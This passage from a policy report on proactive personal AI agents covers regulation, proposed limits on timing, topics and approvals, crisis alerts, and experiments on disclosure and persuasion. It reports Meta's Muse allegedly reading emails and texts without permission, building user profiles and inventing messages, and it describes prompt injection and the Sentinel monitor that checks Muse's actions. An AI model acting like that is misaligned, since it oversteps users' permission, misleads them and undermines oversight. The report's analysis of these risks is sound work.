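Muse allegedly builds profiles of users and may have shown people other users' personal details, including bank balances. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* adds reports that Muse read emails and texts without permission, and that shared chat links may have exposed one user's balances to another. Under Montana's consumer protection laws, the case would depend on whether Meta did enough to make Muse safe and secure. Knudsen's announcement does not name the other states in the probe.

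Meta has 30 days to respond, so its answer is due around 23 December. Paul reported before the demand that, according to Meta, Muse invented many of the messages that alarmed the company's employees.

If that is true, the allegation about leaked balances becomes much weaker, because an invented balance doesn't expose anyone's account. The allegation about profiles doesn't depend on whether the balances were invented, and Meta didn't dispute TIME's findings about those files. It is still unclear whether keeping them is unlawful in Montana, particularly when users connected their inboxes voluntarily but the people in the files didn't agree to anything.

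The demand focuses on data and children. It doesn't directly address whether Muse's unrequested messages help people or pressure them, although Muse's notes on which nudges work would presumably count as documents about the use of data. An overseer elsewhere could specifically request those notes, along with the logs of when Muse sent messages unprompted.

Such investigations can take years. In 2021, Knudsen began investigating Meta over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on children. Buhrmaster reports that the investigation ended in a $17 billion settlement with many states, announced this August. Muse had about 11.2 million accounts within three months of its launch, according to KISS FM, so a remedy in 2031 would do little for its first users. A coalition of states is also investigating OpenAI. In June 2026, New York subpoenaed the company on the coalition's behalf, seeking records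 on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026).

### Federal rules on marketing calls, texts and emails

American marketing law, like the ePrivacy Directive, depends heavily on the channel. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires prior consent for calls that use an artificial voice, and the consent must be written if the call is for marketing. The Federal Communications Commission confirmed in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. An agent therefore needs its user's written consent before it phones her to recommend a product.

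Texts get less protection than many people assume. The Act also restricts messages from automatic dialling systems, but in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that texts its own user at the number she gave it doesn't normally do that. Federal rules separately ban telephone solicitations before 8 am and after 9 pm in the recipient's time zone, and regulators have applied them to texts. This is one of the few legal limits on when a company may contact someone. But a message isn't a solicitation if the recipient has given permission or already does business with the sender, as is true of most of an agent's users.

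The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 doesn't require consent for commercial email. Each message must accurately identify its sender and subject, say that it is an advertisement, include a postal address and offer a way to opt out, which the sender must honour within ten business days. Messages that mainly carry out or confirm a transaction are exempt from most of these requirements. An agent's morning briefing with nine appointments and one paid suggestion could fall outside the rules because its main purpose isn't commercial.

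Agents are most likely to contact their users through app notifications, which fall outside both laws because they use neither a phone number nor an email address.

### Companion chatbot laws in California and New York

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, and a New York law in force since November 2025 regulate chatbots that people use as companions. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. They differ in when operators must remind people what they are talking to:

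| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice that it is an AI** | When a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day |
| **Reminders in long conversations** | Every three hours for users known to be minors, including a suggestion to take a break | Every three hours for everyone, repeating that it isn't human |
| **Who can enforce it** | People the violation injures, who can claim at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

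Whether these laws cover a general assistant depends on their definitions, which differ more than their requirements do. California's law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Many people use general assistants for company as well as work, so the exemption is hard for providers to claim.

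Whether New York's law applies depends on what a system is designed to do. An AI companion must simulate a sustained human-like relationship in all three of these ways: remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency are exempt. This is the only law discussed here whose coverage depends partly on whether a system speaks first, and only questions about emotions count. A dot that volunteers a cheaper internet plan isn't a companion under this definition, but it might become one if it began asking its user how she was feeling.

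Muse is probably closer to the line than dots is. Meta instructs Muse to strengthen its relationship with users and pick up inside jokes, which would be good evidence of what Meta designed it to do. No court has settled the question for either product, and a provider could avoid it by following both laws.

Even then, the reminders would rarely appear. The agent in the earlier example sends 5.4 messages a day. If its user spends two minutes on each, she uses it for about 11 minutes a day, far short of three continuous hours. Legislators wrote these rules for people who can't stop talking to a chatbot, but a proactive agent can also take up a user's attention by interrupting her briefly and often.

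### The FDA's line between wellness advice and a medical device

Software in the United States can count as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate, cure or prevent a disease. Congress excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to disease. Under its guidance on general wellness products, which it revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration also largely refrains from regulating low-risk products that help people manage a condition through well-established healthy habits.

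A small change in wording can therefore matter. "You've been sitting for three hours, how about a walk?" is wellness advice, while "Your messages suggest you have depression, try this breathing programme to treat it" claims to diagnose and treat a condition. The FDA looks at a product's intended use, including how the company advertises it, so a disclaimer in the settings wouldn't necessarily turn the second message into wellness advice.

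This test suits a product with one stated purpose, but a general agent can send both the walking message and the depression message without anyone at the provider having written either. The overseer should ask the provider to test the messages the agent actually sends for diagnostic and treatment claims, since the agent's advertising may contain none. The agency's rules also barely cover wellness messages that are merely useless, frequent or upsetting.

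### China's rules on human-like services

China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that simulate a human personality and way of communicating to offer sustained emotional interaction. Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them of the time after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. Providers may not design a service to replace people's social lives or make users dependent. The easy-exit requirement addresses the companion apps described earlier that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. The California and New York laws don't mention this tactic.

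The measures don't cover work assistants or question-answering services that involve no sustained emotional interaction, so their scope is limited in a similar way to New York's. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms may apply more widely. They require providers to offer users either an option that isn't based on the user's personal characteristics or a simple way to switch off personalised recommendations. That could apply to an agent's restaurant tips whether or not the agent acts like a friend.

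### One message under every rule

Suppose that at 11:40 one night the woman with the television gets a notification from her agent: "You've had a hard month and you're barely sleeping. Larkfield has a therapist free at nine tomorrow. Shall I book it?" The agent inferred from emails to her sister that she'd had a hard month. It sent the message at that hour because she rarely refuses anything after ten. Larkfield, a fictional clinic, pays the agent's provider $50 for each booking, which the message doesn't mention.

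| Rule | Does it apply? | What must the provider do? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, manipulation and vulnerability | Probably not, since an ordinary appointment is unlikely to cause significant harm | Nothing more, unless the treatment is dangerous or ruinously expensive |
| AI Act, transparency | Yes | Make clear that an AI sent the message |
| GDPR | Yes, because the agent inferred something about her health | Get explicit consent to this use of her emails beforehand |
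| ePrivacy Directive | Yes for an email or text, arguably for a notification | Get consent to marketing for partners |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Yes | Disclose the payment and don't exploit her distress |
| FTC Act | Yes | Disclose the payment and keep her health details from Larkfield unless she agrees |
| US text and email rules | Not to a notification | For an email, label the advertisement and offer an opt-out |
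| California and New York companion laws | Only if the agent counts as a companion | Give the AI notice and have a crisis procedure |
| FDA rules | Probably not, since a human would provide the treatment | Avoid diagnosing her |
| China's human-like AI measures | Only if the agent offers sustained emotional interaction | Disclose the AI and don't encourage dependence |

In the EU, the GDPR would prohibit this message however it was worded. Agreeing to "personalised suggestions" isn't explicit consent for an agent to look for signs of mental illness in the user's emails to her sister. Those emails also contain data about her sister, who gave no consent.

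In the United States, the provider's biggest problem is the payment, and an older law may matter more than any rule on AI. California forbids licensed health professionals to pay for patient referrals, with some exceptions for advertising. A fee for each booking looks more like a referral payment than a monthly advertising fee does, so Larkfield's therapists could be at risk even if the agent's provider isn't. Claiming that the agent itself offers therapy would create a different legal problem. In August 2025, the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) announced an investigation of chatbots allegedly presented as mental health services.

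If she had told the agent that she didn't want to live any more, and the agent counted as a companion chatbot under California or New York law, it would have had to refer her to a crisis service. An appointment at nine the next morning would not have been enough. Neither law requires a referral from an agent that doesn't count as a companion, even though its user would be in the same danger.

Now suppose the provider gives up the commission, gets her explicit consent to use her emails for health suggestions, and labels the message as coming from an AI. The marketing rules then mostly stop applying, because nobody is paying for the suggestion and the provider doesn't sell therapy. The agent can still send the message at 11:40, when she is tired and least likely to refuse. In the EU, she could challenge how her reactions were used to choose the time, if she knew about it. In the United States,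 a regulator would have to show that an unpaid suggestion to see a therapist caused substantial injury. An overseer who thinks the agent should wait until morning will have to write that limit into the product's own rules.

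## Setting limits on timing, frequency, topics and actions

If the user has consented and nobody is paying for the suggestion, little in the law stops an agent from recommending a therapist at 11:40 at night. The provider therefore has to build in its own limits on how often the agent may contact the user, at what hours, on which subjects, and what it may do without her approval. Any of these limits can be too loose or too tight, so the overseer also needs to be able to recognize a badly set one.

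### A daily cap across all channels

A cap on messages is the simplest limit, but it works only if the provider counts the right messages. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that people can reach the same agent through ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. A limit of three unrequested messages a day on each channel would allow nine in total, so the cap has to cover all channels together. Alerts that the user asked for, such as a warning about a higher bill, shouldn't count towards it. Requests for approval should count when they follow from the agent's own suggestion, because otherwise the agent could avoid the cap by phrasing every tip as a request for approval.

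A cap helps only if the agent can tell its better messages from its worse ones. The agent in the earlier example sends 1.6 useful and 3.8 useless messages a day, which leaves its user 2.6 units better off. Suppose the provider caps it at three messages a day. If the agent drops messages at random, about 0.9 useful and 2.1 useless ones remain, and her gain falls to about 1.4 units. If it ranks them well, so that the 2.4 messages it drops include only 0.2 useful ones, her gain rises to 4 units. An agent that stops after its first three messages can't rank them against later ones, so three restaurant tips before lunch would block an afternoon warning about a scheduling conflict.

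Users should have a say in how many unprompted messages an agent sends, but they need to see the real count first. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) found that people wanted about half as many phone notifications as they thought they received, and that they received far more than they thought.

If users open the first message of the day much more often than the last, the daily cap on messages is probably too high. To find out whether the cap is too low, the provider can have raters compare the usefulness of the messages held back with that of the messages delivered. If the two sets are equally useful, either the cap is too low or the agent can't rank messages by usefulness.

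### Quiet hours and bundled delivery

The provider also has to choose whether to send each message when it is ready or hold messages for a few fixed times. Fitz and colleagues tested this with 237 smartphone owners in India. For two weeks, an app delivered their notifications as usual, hourly, in three daily batches (9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or not at all. Participants could still open any app to check for something urgent, and every evening they rated their day from 1 to 7. Bold figures in the table differ significantly from those for usual delivery.

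| Average daily rating | As usual | Three batches | Hourly batches | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | **2.32** | **2.39** | **2.07** |
| Able to concentrate | 4.55 | **5.18** | 4.86 | 4.83 |
| Stressed | 2.81 | **2.42** | 2.64 | 2.94 |
| Missing important notifications | 2.74 | **3.62** | 3.23 | **3.47** |
| Anxious | 2.68 | 2.89 | 2.75 | **3.17** |

Delivering notifications in three batches a day worked best. People in that group also unlocked their phones about a third less often than people who received notifications as usual. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other significant effect.

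The evidence is weaker than it looks from these figures. Fitz and colleagues compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and they left out the 31% of participants who answered too few surveys. They also batched every notification on the phone. A personal agent may send only a few of the dozens of notifications people get each day, so bundling its messages would probably have a smaller effect.

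A provider can test its own schedule, but it shouldn't rely on asking users afterwards whether the schedule helped. When Fitz and colleagues asked, participants reported no awareness of the benefits that their own daily ratings had shown. *Beyond the Buzz*, a 2025 trial of turning notifications off, suggests better measures. It combined daily diaries from 205 people with logs of what they did on their phones.

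Even the group with three batches worried more about missing something important. An agent that bundles its messages should therefore let the user check what is waiting at any time, and it needs a narrow exception for urgent matters. One workable test is whether waiting for the next delivery would make her lose something she could still save by acting sooner. News of a cancelled 6 am flight passes this test, but news of a refund that the shop will honour until Friday does not.

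The same exception can apply to quiet hours. American rules allow telephone sales calls only between 8 am and 9 pm, which is a reasonable starting point for someone who sleeps at night. The agent shouldn't shorten quiet hours because a user answers messages at midnight, since she may be too tired to refuse.

If users leave most "urgent" messages unread until morning, the exception for urgent messages is too wide. The schedule is too strict if many messages lose their value while they wait, for example because an offer has ended. The provider should also count the items in each delivery, since holding messages until eight in the morning does little to limit them if 30 suggestions then arrive together.

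### Topics the agent may raise

Banning whole subjects would keep a lot of useful information from users. An agent that could never mention money, for example, couldn't tell the woman with the television about her $300. A better rule separates practical facts from judgements about the user's life. The table applies this rule to four subjects.

| Subject | The agent may raise without being asked | The agent may raise only after she asks for help with it |
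|---|---|---|
| Health | An appointment in her calendar | Symptoms, mood, weight, drinking, treatment |
| Money | A price drop, a higher bill | Debt, borrowing, investing, choice of insurance |
| Relationships | A birthday, a dinner she is hosting | Quarrels, dating, private messages she hasn't answered |
| Politics | Nothing | How, when and where to vote |

Unanswered messages may be a personal matter as well as a practical one. Ma describes the Meta employee whom Muse reminded to reply to her sister. Many people would be glad of such a reminder, but an agent can't easily tell whether someone has forgotten to reply or has decided not to.

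Permission should be specific. Someone who says "help me cut down on drinking" has allowed messages about alcohol but not about her weight. Using a product for a subject also isn't permission for unprompted messages about it. OpenAI announced a personal finance feature for ChatGPT in May 2026, and a person who asks it about her mortgage hasn't invited her agent to bring up her savings at breakfast. Even on permitted subjects, lock-screen notifications should be neutral, such as "You have an appointment at 3" without the clinic's name, because a colleague might see them.

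Political messages need a stricter rule because they can also harm people who didn't agree to receive them. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a message encouraging them to vote. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012) that the message led to about 340,000 extra votes, mostly through the friends of people who saw it. A provider whose agents reminded only some users could change who votes without mentioning any candidate. Agents should therefore send the same official information to everyone who has asked for voting reminders.

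If users often delete a memory or disconnect an account soon after a message on some subject, the agent is probably raising that subject too freely. If they keep asking about something the agent could have told them, the limit may be too tight. An agent can also act on an off-limits subject without naming it, for example by suggesting more walks because it has inferred depression. An auditor can detect this by comparing trial accounts like those in the deletion test, but which differ only in the sensitive fact.

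### Stricter rules for minors and people in distress

For users under 18, the agent should start with reminders that the teenager has set and practical facts from their calendar. It shouldn't make purchases, keep notes on what the teenager responds to, or send messages because they haven't used it for a while. Quiet hours should cover school lessons as well as the night. If the provider doubts someone's age, these settings should apply until it has better evidence. The settings are based more on caution than on trials, and their strictness gives teenagers a reason to pose as adults. A provider can look for this by checking how many supposed adults have school timetables in their calendars.

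Parents can help supervise a teenager's agent, but they shouldn't get regular reports on what the teenager discusses with it. OpenAI lets parents receive an alert when a linked teenage account shows signs of acute distress, which is a defensible exception for serious danger. A daily list of topics would be much harder to defend, especially when the teenager's problems are at home.

Adults in distress pose a different problem, because the agent has to look for signs of distress to protect them, and a provider could use the same signs to sell them things. The safest rule is that these signs may reduce what the agent does but never increase it. If a user seems to be in crisis, the agent should hold back product suggestions and optional tips for a couple of days, and stop proposing anything she couldn't undo. It shouldn't use her distress to choose what to bring up or when to contact her. It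 should keep sending reminders she asked for, such as one to take her medicine, and still offer crisis help if she talks about harming herself. An overseer can test the rule by giving trial accounts a history of distress. The rule isn't working if those accounts get as many product suggestions as others, and it goes too far if they stop getting the medicine reminder.

### A ladder of actions

An agent that notices the cheaper television has several ways to respond, each more intrusive than the last.

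| Step | What happens with the refund | When to allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The agent notes the price drop and tells nobody | Always, except for warnings she has asked for |
| Suggestion | It tells her that she could claim $300 | On permitted subjects, within the daily cap |
| Draft | It fills in the claim but doesn't send it | If it uses only data she has shared for such tasks |
| Action with approval | It sends the claim after she agrees | For anything that spends money, contacts someone or reveals her data |
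| Action without approval | It sends the claim and tells her afterwards | Only for cheap, reversible actions of a kind she has authorised |

The agents on sale already follow parts of such a ladder. Southern reported that the research dots do unprompted is read-only, and their purchases need approval. According to Ortiz, dots can now also sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. Users therefore need to approve each consequential action, not just the login. Someone who lets an agent into her airline account to check a booking hasn't agreed to let it change her flight.

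Muse also asks before it sends an email or buys something. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes in general terms how its separate monitor, the Sentinel, checks outgoing actions. If the Sentinel finds no existing rule that authorises an action, it asks the user, and Muse can't override it. This separation matters because of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in an email or web page the agent reads. A tricked agent might try to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, but it couldn't approve its own request.

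A monitor like this can only be as strict as the rules it applies. If a user has a rule authorising Muse to send email for her, it may cover a disastrous reply to her boss as well as a polite one. An overseer should ask which rules are in force on a typical account, and what share of outgoing actions go ahead under those rules without the user being asked to approve them.

### How often to ask for approval

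When an agent repeatedly asks for approval during a task with dozens of actions, users sometimes tune out the requests, as the AI company Anthropic acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, an account of how it designs its agents. Its assistant Claude lets people set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Claude Code, its programming agent, can also show the user a whole plan to edit and approve before it starts. Approving a plan works better for tasks the user has requested than for unrequested suggestions, because the user would have to study a plan for something they never wanted done.

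Another option is for the agent to ask for approval only at risky steps. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, tested this with 450 people in the United States. Participants supplied real personal information, including facts they wanted to keep from the others in a group chat. An agent then wrote messages for them in the chat, which was either a work meeting with simulated colleagues or a discussion of travel plans with simulated relatives. The agent asked for approval of every message, asked only when a second model detected sensitive information, or never asked.

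People whose agent asked only at risky steps felt more in control than those whose agent always asked, by 0.48 on the study's scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). They were also better at spotting when the agent had revealed something private. When the agent had access to all their information, asking selectively also lowered privacy concern by 0.79 and raised trust by 0.49. Never asking did not differ significantly from always asking.

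Limiting the data the agent could read had a larger effect than changing when it asked for approval. Among people whose agent always asked, keeping sensitive information away from it lowered concern by 1.39 and raised trust by 0.88. A provider shouldn't let an agent read everything just because its approval requests are well chosen.

Each participant used the agent once, in a study that took about 15 minutes, so this experiment can't show how people would respond to their thousandth request. The agent was also doing a task that participants had been given, whereas a proactive agent may ask for approval of something the user hadn't considered. Users can feel in control when they aren't, because they never see a request about a risk that the detector misses.

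A simple calculation shows how good the detector has to be. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day, four of them risky. If it asks about all 40, the user reads a quarter of the requests properly. If it asks about only a few, she reads 90% of them. Let $q$ be the share of risky actions that the detector recognises. Asking selectively puts more risky actions in front of an attentive user when

$$0.9\,q > 0.25,$$

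that is, when the detector recognises more than about 28% of them. At 80%, she properly checks 72% of risky actions instead of 25%. The cost is that nobody checks the other 36 in advance, so they have to be cheap and easy to undo.

These reading rates are invented, but a provider can measure the real ones. If users agree to it, the provider can occasionally insert an obviously wrong request, such as a payment to an unknown shop, and count how many users approve it. Approving the request has no effect. If many users approve it, the agent is asking too often or too vaguely. If users often reverse actions that the agent took alone, it is asking too rarely. A request should state the amount, the recipient and what will happen, and the approval should expire.

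*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* proposes to reduce the burden further with a model that manages permissions automatically. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied what influences people's decisions about an agent's access to data, so that the model could take those factors into account. This could work well for minor matters, such as which calendar to read. But an agent shouldn't make payments or message other people based on a prediction that the user would agree, because she hasn't actually agreed.

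### Defaults and the off switch

Unrequested messages should stay off until the user turns them on. People tend to keep default settings, so if messages were on by default, leaving them on would be weak evidence that users want them. Employees should get the same choice when their company makes an agent available to everyone.

Many people who would benefit may never find the setting, so a provider can ask every new user once, with examples of real messages and two equally prominent answers. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues studied a similar approach to pensions in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). When a company required new employees to choose whether to enrol, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. An overseer can therefore reject automatic enrolment and still ensure that users know about the feature.

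Users should be able to pause the agent's unprompted messages in one step, from any message on any channel, without giving a reason. They should be able to pause for a day, a week or indefinitely, and still get the alerts they asked for. A pause should also stop any background reading that serves only to produce suggestions. Otherwise, they may return to a week's backlog of suggestions.

The agent shouldn't urge users to turn messages back on. The mental health chatbot Wysa resumes its notifications after a short pause. That may be justified for people in a treatment programme, but a general agent should treat a pause as an instruction and leave the setting where the user can find it. If people disconnect their accounts or delete the app without ever pausing its messages, the pause control is probably too hard to find.

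### When silence does harm

A provider that is blamed for every needless message but never for a missed warning will build an agent that sends very few messages. Its users would then face late fees, missed appointments, and perhaps worse. In Fitz and colleagues' experiment, people who got no notifications also felt more anxious than people with usual delivery, and they concentrated no better. The researchers suggest that this was partly because participants couldn't change the setting, which is a good reason to let users loosen most limits themselves.

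Suicide risk is the hardest case. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began to release a feature that lets ChatGPT alert someone else when a user may be in danger. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. The feature stays off unless that person agrees.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages her to get in touch herself and suggests how to begin.
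3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If they judge the danger serious, the contact gets a short email, text or app notification. It explains that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It includes no chat details.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now alert your 'Trusted Contact' in critical moments* (2026) notes that ChatGPT had featured in many self-harm cases and that OpenAI had faced lawsuits over them.

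An alert like this breaks nearly every limit proposed so far. It concerns an extremely sensitive subject, may go out at three in the morning, and gives a bystander information about the user. It is still acceptable, mainly because the user chose the contact in advance and knows an alert may be sent.

Human review is essential here because serious danger is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million enrolled users are in danger in a given month, and the monitoring detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 people in danger and 9,990 who are not, so only about 8% of automatic alerts would be right. If reviewers kept 90% of the true alerts and removed 95% of the false ones, 810 true alerts and about 500 false ones would go out. That ratio seems tolerable when the alert asks a friend to check in, but it would be far less so if the alert went to the police.

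People with nobody to name can't use the feature, and they may be at higher risk. Others may name a partner who later becomes the cause of their distress. Some may stop confiding in ChatGPT once they know that a stranger could read what they wrote. OpenAI's announcement includes no figures on whether alerts help. The company could test this by inviting a random half of users to enrol and later comparing everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. This would avoid withholding alerts at random, which would be indefensible, but it would take a very large number of users because the outcomes are rare.

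The feature responds to what people write to ChatGPT. A personal agent could search for the same signs in a user's email, notes and messages to friends, which she did not write for the agent. It would probably find more people in danger, but it would also find many more jokes, song lyrics and mentions of past grief that could be mistaken for signs of danger. A provider should do this only with separate consent and after publishing the error rate of the version that checks only what users write to the chatbot.

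### A limit sheet for one agent

The sheet below is for the agent used by the woman with the television. The agent is a general assistant with access to her email, calendar and shopping accounts. She has turned on unrequested messages and hasn't asked for help with anything sensitive. The numbers are starting points that the provider should revise when the signs in the last column appear.

| Limit | Setting | Exception | Sign that the setting is wrong |
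|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Three unrequested items a day across all channels | Urgent warnings | She ignores later items, or the items held back were just as useful |
| Delivery | 9 am, 3 pm and 8 pm, with waiting items visible in the app | A loss she can still prevent before the next delivery | Items expire while they wait |
| Quiet hours | 9 pm to 8 am, and during meetings | The same urgent losses | She leaves "urgent" messages unread until morning |
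| Health, relationships, debt and investment | Closed | Opens one subject at a time when she asks for help | She deletes memories after a message, or asks why she wasn't told |
| Politics | Closed | Official voting information if she asks | Similar users get different reminders |
| Signs of distress | No product suggestions or optional tips for 48 hours | Reminders she asked for continue, and crisis help stays available | Trial accounts with signs of distress still get offers, or lose medicine reminders |
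| Actions without approval | Reading connected accounts, preparing drafts | Other cheap, reversible actions she has authorised by type | She often discards or reverses the agent's work |
| Actions with approval | Spending, sending, cancelling, sharing data | None | People approve obviously wrong test requests |
| Length of an approval | One action, for 24 hours | A longer period that she sets herself | Approvals often expire before the agent can act |
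| Changes to its own limits | Forbidden | None | Its powers grow after she accepts several suggestions |
| Pause | One step from any message, with no attempts to win her back | Alerts she has chosen to keep | Users disconnect accounts without ever pausing |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Off | On if she names someone who accepts, at any hour and after human review | Contacts report many false alarms, or users stop confiding |

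## Telling the user why a message was sent and who benefits

An agent can keep to every limit in the sheet without its user knowing why it sent a message or who benefits. If it recommends a cheaper internet plan at 3 pm, she can judge the price herself, but she can't see that the agent read her bill, that the plan's seller pays the agent's provider, or that an even cheaper plan exists. The EU's transparency rules would require the provider to tell her only that the message comes from an AI, so an overseer has to decide what else the provider should tell her.

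### What to tell the user, and when

| When | What the user should learn |
|---|---|
| At set-up | What the agent watches, which events can trigger a message, how the provider makes money, and how to stop the messages |
| With each message | Why it came now, which data the agent used, who gains if she accepts, and whether the message is part of an experiment |
| Every month | How many unrequested messages the agent sent, what they led to, and what the provider earned from them |

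Few people will read a list of 20 permissions on their first day. It is better to explain each source of information when the user connects it, with an example of a message it could trigger. Set-up is the only time to tell the user that the provider withholds some messages at random to measure whether they help, because a withheld message can't include a notice. If the provider is comparing two wordings, it can include the notice in the message.

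Each message has little space, so the provider can put most of this information one tap away. But the message itself should always show who benefits, since the user can't work that out from the rest of it. Users can read Muse's files, but a user who doesn't suspect a commission has no reason to look.

The monthly summary matters because people underestimate how many notifications they get. Even an agent that keeps to three unrequested messages a day can send 90 a month. The summary could show that the user accepted 11 of the 90, spent $140 as a result, and earned the provider $9. The provider shouldn't claim that the agent saved her $212 if she would have found half of those savings herself. It can estimate that share from its holdout group, and should leave the claim out if it doesn't have one.

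### Does a nudge still work when people know about it?

A provider might object that explaining a message will make it less effective. The philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges such as defaults "typically work best in the dark". *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this claim with a mock version of the form on which people state what medical care they want at the end of life. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50.

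The form covered five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. Half the participants received it with answers favouring comfort already ticked, and the other half with answers favouring prolonging life. Some learned about the ticked answers before they began and others only after they finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

| Share choosing comfort | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Effect of the default |
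|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Second form, for people who had no warning on the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning may have weakened the default's effect, but it didn't remove it. Loewenstein and colleagues present this as good news, since a hospital can be open about a default and still steer people towards the care most of them want. But the result is worrying for anyone concerned about manipulation, because people who knew about the default and then got a blank form still gave different answers depending on which boxes the researchers had ticked first.

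*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, a working paper by Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues that a journal published in 2018, describes an experiment in which 214 students in Rotterdam received €10 each in real money and were asked how much they would donate to a climate fund. Students gave an average of €1.67 when they saw no default and €3.24 when €8 was preselected. Three more groups saw the €8 default with a notice. They gave an average of €2.49 when the notice warned that the default might influence them, €2.92 when it said the default was meant to encourage higher donations, and €2.85 when it did both.

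Donations did not differ significantly among the four groups with a default, but each group had only about 40 students. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the warning about influence could have reduced donations by as much as €2.03 or raised them by as much as €0.53. The default had added €1.57, so we can't rule out that this warning cancelled the default's effect completely.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem of small numbers in such experiments by combining 117 results from 23 publications. It found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 standard deviations, but most of its corrections for publication bias reduced that advantage to about zero. It found no sign that disclosure makes nudges fail. However, 103 of the 117 results concern defaults, and only two come from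 the field, so the paper offers useful evidence about a preticked box in an agent's approval request but little evidence about a notification that presents an argument.

### Labelling the author or revealing the purpose

Experiments on persuasive text are closer to what an agent does. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96.

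Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, includes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI. But Gallegos and colleagues measured how arguments affected people's views, which may not match how persuasive people judge those arguments to be.

A label might matter more in a live conversation, or the problem might be that it gives people the wrong kind of information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both possibilities in July 2026. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and was instructed to persuade them without admitting it. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third also saw which position the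 chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and the warning "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion."

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| It is an AI | 13.1 points |
| It is an AI, and here are its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label failed even though 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. It gave them no new information, since 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Revealing the aim halved the effect on average across all kinds of policies, whether or not people had initially supported them.

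The fuller notice disclosed the aim, the method and the instruction to hide the aim together, so the experiment can't show which part worked. Participants also had to look at the card for at least ten seconds, which users are unlikely to do three times a day, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the effect may weaken as people get used to such notices. People who saw the fuller notice also supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives providers a good reason to keep their notices vague unless they are required to say more.

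Revealing a commercial aim has worked less well. In the e-book experiment described earlier, Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote some books and marked those books "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who got no warning. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart.

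The stakes may explain part of the contrast with the British experiment, because someone drawn to a sponsored novel has little reason to resist it. The notice was also less specific. A "Sponsored" label marks a product, but much of the chatbot's persuasion consisted of describing the other books flatly or adding doubts about them. Those two tactics were the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book. Sometimes the chatbot even presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, which is a good reason not to let the model word the notices.

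### When disclosing a payment backfires

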